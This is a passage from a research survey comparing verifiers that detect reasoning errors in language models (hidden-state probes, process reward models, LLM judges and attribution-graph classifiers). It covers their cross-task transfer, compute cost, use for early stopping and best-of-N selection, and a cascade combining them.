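|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.799 | 0.554 (Java), 0.532 (C++) | 0.514 |
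| Java | 0.681 | 0.622 (Python), 0.587 (C++) | 0.575 |
| C++ | 0.722 | 0.593 (Java), 0.571 (Python) | 0.591 |

On Python, classifiers trained on Java or C++ keep less than 20% of the advantage over chance that a Python-trained classifier has. The score of 0.532 is consistent with guessing, even if He and colleagues tested on every labeled Python line. Transfer to Java works better. The Python-trained classifier keeps about two thirds of the advantage that a Java-trained classifier has there.

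He and colleagues support their conclusion by comparing each result with maximum probability, which all six transferred classifiers beat. But maximum probability isn't always the strongest baseline. On C++, the hidden-state score CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.591, higher than the Python classifier's and about equal to the Java classifier's.

This was also an easy test of transfer, because all three languages used the same programming tasks. A classifier trained on Python could learn from its graphs which tasks are hard, and the same tasks are probably hard in Java. Line position is another shared cue, because the labeling method makes later lines more likely to count as wrong in any language. Either cue could produce AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.62, even if faulty reasoning had no common signature across languages. To support the claim of universality, researchers would need to test the classifier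 on new tasks in the new language and compare it with a baseline that uses only the line's position.

### Do errors really differ between tasks?

Verifiers may transfer poorly between tasks because the model has no common internal sign of error, so failures in arithmetic differ from failures in logic inside the model. Zhao and colleagues favor this explanation for computational graphs, and Azizian and colleagues favor it for hidden states. Alternatively, a common sign may exist, but a classifier trained on one task relies on other cues that happen to work there. Ying and colleagues argue for this explanation.

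We can't decide between them from a failed transfer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a step has two measurable properties: A, a true sign of error, and B, the length of the text so far. In the first task, wrong steps have A = 1 and B = 1, and right steps have A = 0 and B = 0. A classifier that learned the score A + 3B would separate them perfectly. In a second task, the errors come early, so wrong steps have A = 1 and B = 0, and right steps have A = 0 and B = 1. Wrong steps then score 1 and right steps score 3, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0, although A alone would have separated them in both tasks.

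Training on both tasks would push the classifier to use A, but success on both wouldn't prove that A exists. Without A, a classifier could recognize the task, then treat a high B as a warning in the first task and a low B as a warning in the second. It would score perfectly on both tasks but have no rule for a third. CRV's joint classifier could work this way, since decision trees are good at learning such rules and the three tasks' graphs are probably easy to tell apart.

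A linear probe can also combine several rules. Azizian and colleagues trained seven probes separately and added up their weights, and the sum worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets. Joint training may therefore have done little more than combine seven separate signals. Only a test on a task left out of training can show whether the verifier has learned something more general.

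For this reason, Ying and colleagues' success on all their datasets is weaker evidence for a common signal than it appears. They also found a single direction that classified statements from every dataset with an accuracy of at least 0.85, but they acknowledge that such a direction could combine several narrower ones.

### What the geometry of the probes can show

Azizian and colleagues support the first reading by comparing the probes' weights. They measured the cosine similarity between pairs of probes, which is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, and pairs with more similar weights tended to transfer better. Probes limited to a few of the numbers in the hidden state mostly used different ones for different datasets.

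Two probes can rank answers similarly even if their weights have low cosine similarity. For example, suppose hidden states have two numbers, with variances of 1 and 0.01 across answers. Probes with the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but they rank most answers similarly because their weights differ only on the second number, which hardly varies.

Ying and colleagues therefore take the variation in the data into account. For probes with weights a and b, and a matrix Σ that holds the variances and covariances of the hidden states in the test data, they calculate

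cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

In the example, this gives 0.91 / 1.09, or about 0.83. Across pairs of datasets, the new measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

The 98% is less surprising given that the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained on that kind of data and ranks it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate with it must also rank the data well. The measure can't predict transfer to a task without labels, because it requires a probe trained on that task. The result does show that perpendicular weights are poor evidence for separate kinds of error.

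Azizian and colleagues have a stronger argument. They searched for the best weighted combination of the probes for six datasets to use on a seventh, using the seventh's own labels. The best combination did worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh dataset. If the six probes had each picked up a good part of a common signal, a combination should have done better. But this test can't rule out a common signal that all six probes missed, because no combination of them would contain it.

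### Better labels and tests on unseen tasks

If narrow classifiers rely on the wrong cues, removing those cues from the training data should improve transfer. Bhandari and colleagues tried this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer. Their probe predicts whether the word matches the answer's correctness. A right answer followed by "True" is a match, and so is a wrong answer followed by "False". Each word follows half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so the answer's length or style doesn't predict a match by itself.

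They trained only on TriviaQA and compared this probe with an ordinary correctness probe at the end of the answer.

| Model | HaluEval, balanced labels | HaluEval, ordinary labels | PopQA, balanced labels | PopQA, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.694 | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.678 | 0.607 | 0.573 | 0.585 |

The balanced labels gave better transfer in five of six cases. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probe was better for Gemma and Llama, as one would expect if it relied on cues specific to that dataset. For Qwen, the ordinary probe was also worse on TriviaQA, so it may have transferred less well to HaluEval simply because it was a weaker probe.

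The method doesn't fully rule out shortcuts, because the probes were small neural networks, which can combine two cues. If short answers are usually right, a probe can still use length by learning that "True" after a short answer is probably a match and "False" probably isn't. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They changed both the labels and the token that the probe reads, so it isn't certain that the labels caused the improvement.

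The two studies that left out whole datasets disagree. In Cho and colleagues' tests on Qwen2-7B, training on several datasets brought performance on a new one close to its usual level, but in Azizian and colleagues' tests large gaps remained. The source of the answers may explain part of this. Azizian and colleagues probed models' own answers, so a question's difficulty helps to predict whether the answer is right, and signs of difficulty may vary between datasets. For TruthfulQA, at least, Cho and colleagues paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so difficulty can't help to tell them apart. The disagreement could therefore fit the second reading, that probes transfer better when the training data give them less chance to learn something else. The studies also used different models, layers and datasets, which might explain the disagreement instead.

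For factual questions, the evidence favors some common signal alongside task-specific ones. The evidence on reasoning errors is less clear. Zhang and colleagues' probes transferred well within mathematics and partly to logic, but they may have done so by detecting difficulty. The graph studies don't show whether reasoning errors share a common signal or have only task-specific ones, because neither study trained a classifier on several tasks together and tested it on a task left out of training. Zhao and colleagues' three datasets would allow such a test, with CRV trained on two datasets and tested on the third, leaving out each in turn. A high score would be good evidence for a common sign of error in the graphs, but a low score would be harder to interpret because two tasks may be too few for a classifier to learn which cues to ignore.

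The table gives the main results for each kind of change. Values are AUROCs unless marked otherwise. Values in brackets are for a verifier trained on the target task or model. A dash means none of these studies tested the change.

| What changes | Text verifiers | Probes | Graph-based verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset, same subject | PRM trained on MATH labels did well across ProcessBench | MATH to GSM8K: 0.83 (0.82) | Same coding tasks, new language: 0.53–0.62 (0.68–0.80) |
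| Subject | Mathematics to law: 1.3% better than majority vote (7.9% with law in training) | MATH to logic puzzles: 0.63 (0.67) | Between CRV's tasks: 0.44–0.70 (0.70–0.92) |
| Difficulty | Qwen's 72B PRM, F1: 78.3 on ProcessBench, 37.3 on Hard2Verify | MATH to AIME: 0.76 (0.80) | – |
| Prompt format | – | Factual questions, new token position: worked for one of three models | – |
| Generating model | PRMs work without retraining | Factual questions: 0.44–0.59 (0.68 for GPT-2 Medium) | – |

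## What does each verifier cost, and what is it good for?

A developer can run a PRM on a new model's traces straight away, but usually has to train a new probe or graph classifier for each model. Training a probe can be worth the work because the probe then adds almost no compute per trace. Graphs still take a lot of compute after the classifier is trained.

### Access, set-up and cost per trace

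| Verifier | Access it needs | Set-up for a new model | Extra work per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the written tokens | None | Almost none |
| Self-consistency | Final answers | None | Several more traces |
| PRM or judge | Text of the trace | Usually none | A second model rereads the trace |
| Probe | Hidden states | Labeled traces | Almost none |
| CRV | Weights | Transcoders and labeled steps | An attribution graph for every step |

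Some commercial services return only text, without token probabilities. Text is enough for a PRM or judge if it includes the full trace. If a service returns only a summary of the reasoning, either verifier may miss an error that the summary leaves out.

Li and Zhu compare HSRM, their probe for ranking attempts, with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM. HSRM has about 3,500 times fewer parameters and needs roughly 100,000 times less computation to score a solution. The difference in computation is larger because HSRM reads one hidden state per step, while the PRM processes every token. If a solution has 300 tokens in 10 steps, for example, the PRM has 30 times as many inputs, and 30 × 3,500 is about 100,000.

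Total computation falls much less, because the model still has to write the solutions. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so rereading a solution with the PRM takes over four times as much computation as writing it with Qwen3-1.7B, but only about half as much as writing it with Qwen3-14B. Replacing the PRM with HSRM would save about 82% of the total with Qwen3-1.7B and about 35% with Qwen3-14B.

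HSRM also has to be trained before it can be used. For GSM8K, Li and Zhu sampled 64 attempts at each of 500 problems, a total of 32,000 solutions. A best-of-8 system generates that many for 4,000 questions. A smaller training set may be enough for some uses. With 25 training problems, HSRM's best-of-8 accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B was 83.4%, compared with 86.2% with 500.

CRV takes far more computation to set up and to run. Zhao and colleagues trained its transcoders on 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Others who study Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can reuse those transcoders, but a different model needs its own set. To build a graph, CRV works backward from up to 4,106 nodes, 16 at a time, which can take about 257 backward passes through the model. GSM8K has 8,737 labeled steps, each with its own graph, so the whole set can take up to 2.2 million passes. Zhao and colleagues say that CRV takes too much computation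 to be a practical verifier.

### Stopping early

Reasoning models often continue long after they have found the right answer. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) give an example in which Qwen3-32B works out a person's age. The correct answer is 109. They interrupted the model's 1,060-token trace at several points and asked for an answer. It gave 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and 109 from 512 onward. A verifier that recognized the correct answer at 512 tokens would have saved about half the tokens, but stopping at 256 would have produced a wrong answer.

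Zhang and colleagues used their probe to end R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning traces on MATH at the first intermediate answer whose estimated probability of being correct reached a chosen threshold.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 88.6% | – |
| Stop at a probability of 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at a probability of 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

With the probe's threshold at 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that stopped after a fixed number of answers and used a similar number of tokens. The probe's advantage therefore came from more than the typical length of a trace. However, Zhang and colleagues seem to have used Gemini to find the intermediate answers in finished traces, and a live system would need another way to find them.

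Later probe studies report similar or larger savings. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that its probe kept 98% of full accuracy while saving 26% of tokens, and that it beat cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length. Boppana and colleagues kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy while saving 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Their system returns the answer option that the probe predicts, so it works only for multiple-choice questions.

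In a comparison by Dong and colleagues, a learned rule for stopping early saved only slightly more tokens than a fixed limit per question. The learned rule uses provisional answers and their probabilities. They tuned both methods so that stopping early would spoil the answers to at most 5% of questions. Over 15 combinations of model and task, the limit saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the learned rule 22.7%. The learned rule was 17 percentage points better for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, but 14.3 points worse on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. When they tuned rules on one task and applied them to another, the share of spoiled answers exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks. Retuning the rules on the new task fixed this.

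The broadest comparison is less favorable to probes. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on the same traces from five models and counted the tokens each method used for checking. They retrained the two methods that read hidden states, Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR, on mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics and science for three of the models.

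| Method | What it reads | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | – | 82.4% | 80.2% | 76.6% |
| No reasoning | – | 38.1% | 46.9% | 26.9% |
| Thought Calibration | Hidden states | 66.1% | 30.8% | 55.3% |
| TERMINATOR | Hidden states | 45.0% | 57.2% | 28.6% |
| DEER | Probabilities of trial answers | 77.3% | 68.6% | 72.7% |
| PUMA | Reasoning text and trial answers | 79.9% | 65.1% | 73.8% |

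With Qwen3.5-4B, Thought Calibration did worse than no reasoning at all. Both hidden-state methods failed mainly by stopping too soon, so stricter thresholds might have preserved more accuracy, but with smaller savings. These results therefore don't refute Zhang and colleagues, but they suggest that probe-based stopping is hard to reproduce with other models and training recipes.

Text-based methods also did worse than originally reported. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), which introduced PUMA, reports a 26.2% saving with no loss of accuracy, but in the new test PUMA lost 15 points on Qwen3.5-4B. Waiting until the model repeats an answer before stopping isn't safe either. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines 216 stops that returned an answer the model would later have changed. The stop prevented a correction in 155 cases and preserved a right answer in only 16.

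Very cautious stopping rules avoid this damage but save little computation. *Prune to Probe* (2026) describes a rule that briefly disables parts of the model to test whether it can stop. On held-out MATH problems, the rule made no correct answers wrong but saved only 2.6% of the computation.

Early stopping can also make the reasoning harder to check. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model rate how well the shortened reasoning supported the answer. Even when the answer was correct, the model rated the shortened reasoning lower than the full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons.

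### Choosing among several attempts

Yuan and colleagues sampled 12 attempts per problem and chose the one with the lowest error score from their probe.

| How the answer is chosen | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| Probe | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

HSRM seems more successful, since it usually matched or beat the best of several simple scores. But Li and Zhu didn't compare it with a majority vote, which beat Yuan and colleagues' probe.

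The training data may explain a difference between the probes. Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on one attempt at each of 100 problems, so it could reduce its training loss by detecting difficult problems. That doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same problem. HSRM learned from 64 attempts per problem, with a loss that rewards only ranking attempts correctly within each problem.

The loss explains only a small part of HSRM's performance. When Li and Zhu replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy on the same attempts, HSRM's best-of-8 accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 85.9% to 83.9% on GSM8K and from 66.9% to 66.6% on MATH-500. They varied the number of training problems but not the number of attempts at each, so it is still unknown how much repeated attempts help.

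HSRM may not even be the better ranker. Its within-problem AUROC on MATH-500 was about 0.60 for Qwen3-1.7B. Yuan and colleagues' probe scored roughly 0.65 on Qwen2.5-3B, but that estimate comes from only 18 problems. The two results may differ mostly because a majority vote is harder to beat than the simple scores Li and Zhu used.

A vote is strong because it combines evidence from all the attempts. Suppose 7 of 12 attempts at the pen problem end in the correct answer, 43. A vote always returns 43. A probe with a within-problem AUROC of 0.65 would choose a correct attempt about 79% of the time, if its scores are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. But if only three attempts end in 43 and four end in 41, the vote returns the wrong answer, while the probe still has about a 46% chance of choosing a correct attempt.

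It therefore makes sense to weight each vote by the probe's score. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) tests this with 64 traces per problem from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using a small MLP trained on 10,000 traces as the probe.

| Voting method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 86.7% | 65.0% | 68.1% |
| Weighted by a 7B PRM | 87.5% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| Weighted by the probe | 90.0% | 71.7% | 69.2% |

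The probe did best on all three benchmarks. Its lead over a plain vote on AIME was one problem in 30, averaged over four runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Using the probe alone gives mixed results on factual questions too. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B gave 32 answers to each question. The answer the probe scored highest was right for 77.8% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 77.1% for a vote, and for 45.8% of NQ-open questions, compared with 49.2% for a vote. A probe is more clearly useful where voting is difficult, as with proofs, but these tests all used questions with short answers that a program can compare.

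### When is a graph worth its cost?

Someone who only needs a correct answer has little reason to build a computational graph, because sampling again or asking a judge for a critique takes less compute and requires no transcoders. A graph is useful when a developer wants to know what inside the model produced an error and can use the answer to change the model or its training.

The error should also recur, because explaining a mistake that a model makes once in 10,000 attempts, such as miscalculating 48 − 15, would have little value. If the model often uses a number from the wrong sentence when subtracting, a developer could build graphs for ten of these failures and ten similar steps that the model got right. A feature that appears only in the failures would be a candidate for the editing tests described earlier. These graphs should trace the calculation itself, whereas CRV's graphs trace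 the token after the step.

### A cascade of all three

A developer can save compute by running the lighter methods first and the heavier ones on only a few steps. Suppose there are 1,000 traces of ten steps each, and 100 of the 10,000 steps are wrong. The rates and compute figures here are invented, and one unit is the compute a judge uses to write a critique of one step.

- The probe flags 80% of wrong steps and 20% of right ones.
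- The judge critiques only the flagged steps, and rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.
- A person reads the rejected steps and picks ten errors of the same kind. The developer builds graphs for these and for ten similar correct steps.

| Stage | Steps examined | Cost per step | Total cost | Wrong steps still flagged | Right steps still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 80 | 1,980 |
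| Judge | 2,060 | 1 | 2,060 | 72 | 99 |
| Graph | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | – | – |

The cascade uses 4,061 units, while graphs for every step would use a million. Running the judge on every step would use 10,000 units and find 90 errors, compared with the cascade's 72, but it would also reject 495 correct steps. Of the steps the cascade rejects, 42% are wrong, compared with 15% for the judge alone.

The probe saves much less compute if most of the judge's compute goes to reading the trace rather than writing critiques. If about a fifth of steps were flagged at random, 90% of ten-step traces would contain at least one flagged step, and the judge would have to read all of those traces.

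The calculation also assumes that the probe and the judge make independent mistakes. Both then flag a wrong step with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and a correct step with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Assuming independence may be too optimistic, because an unusual but correct step could mislead both. In the worst case, the probe flags all 495 of the correct steps that the judge would reject, instead of 99 of them, and only 13% of the rejected steps are wrong.

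Overlap matters less for missed errors. The cascade finds between 70 and 80 of the 100 errors, whether the probe and the judge miss the same ones or entirely different ones. To estimate the overlap, the developer could also send the judge a random sample of steps that the probe didn't flag, and have people label both groups. If the judge wrongly rejects correct steps much more often in the flagged group, the two verifiers' mistakes are not independent.
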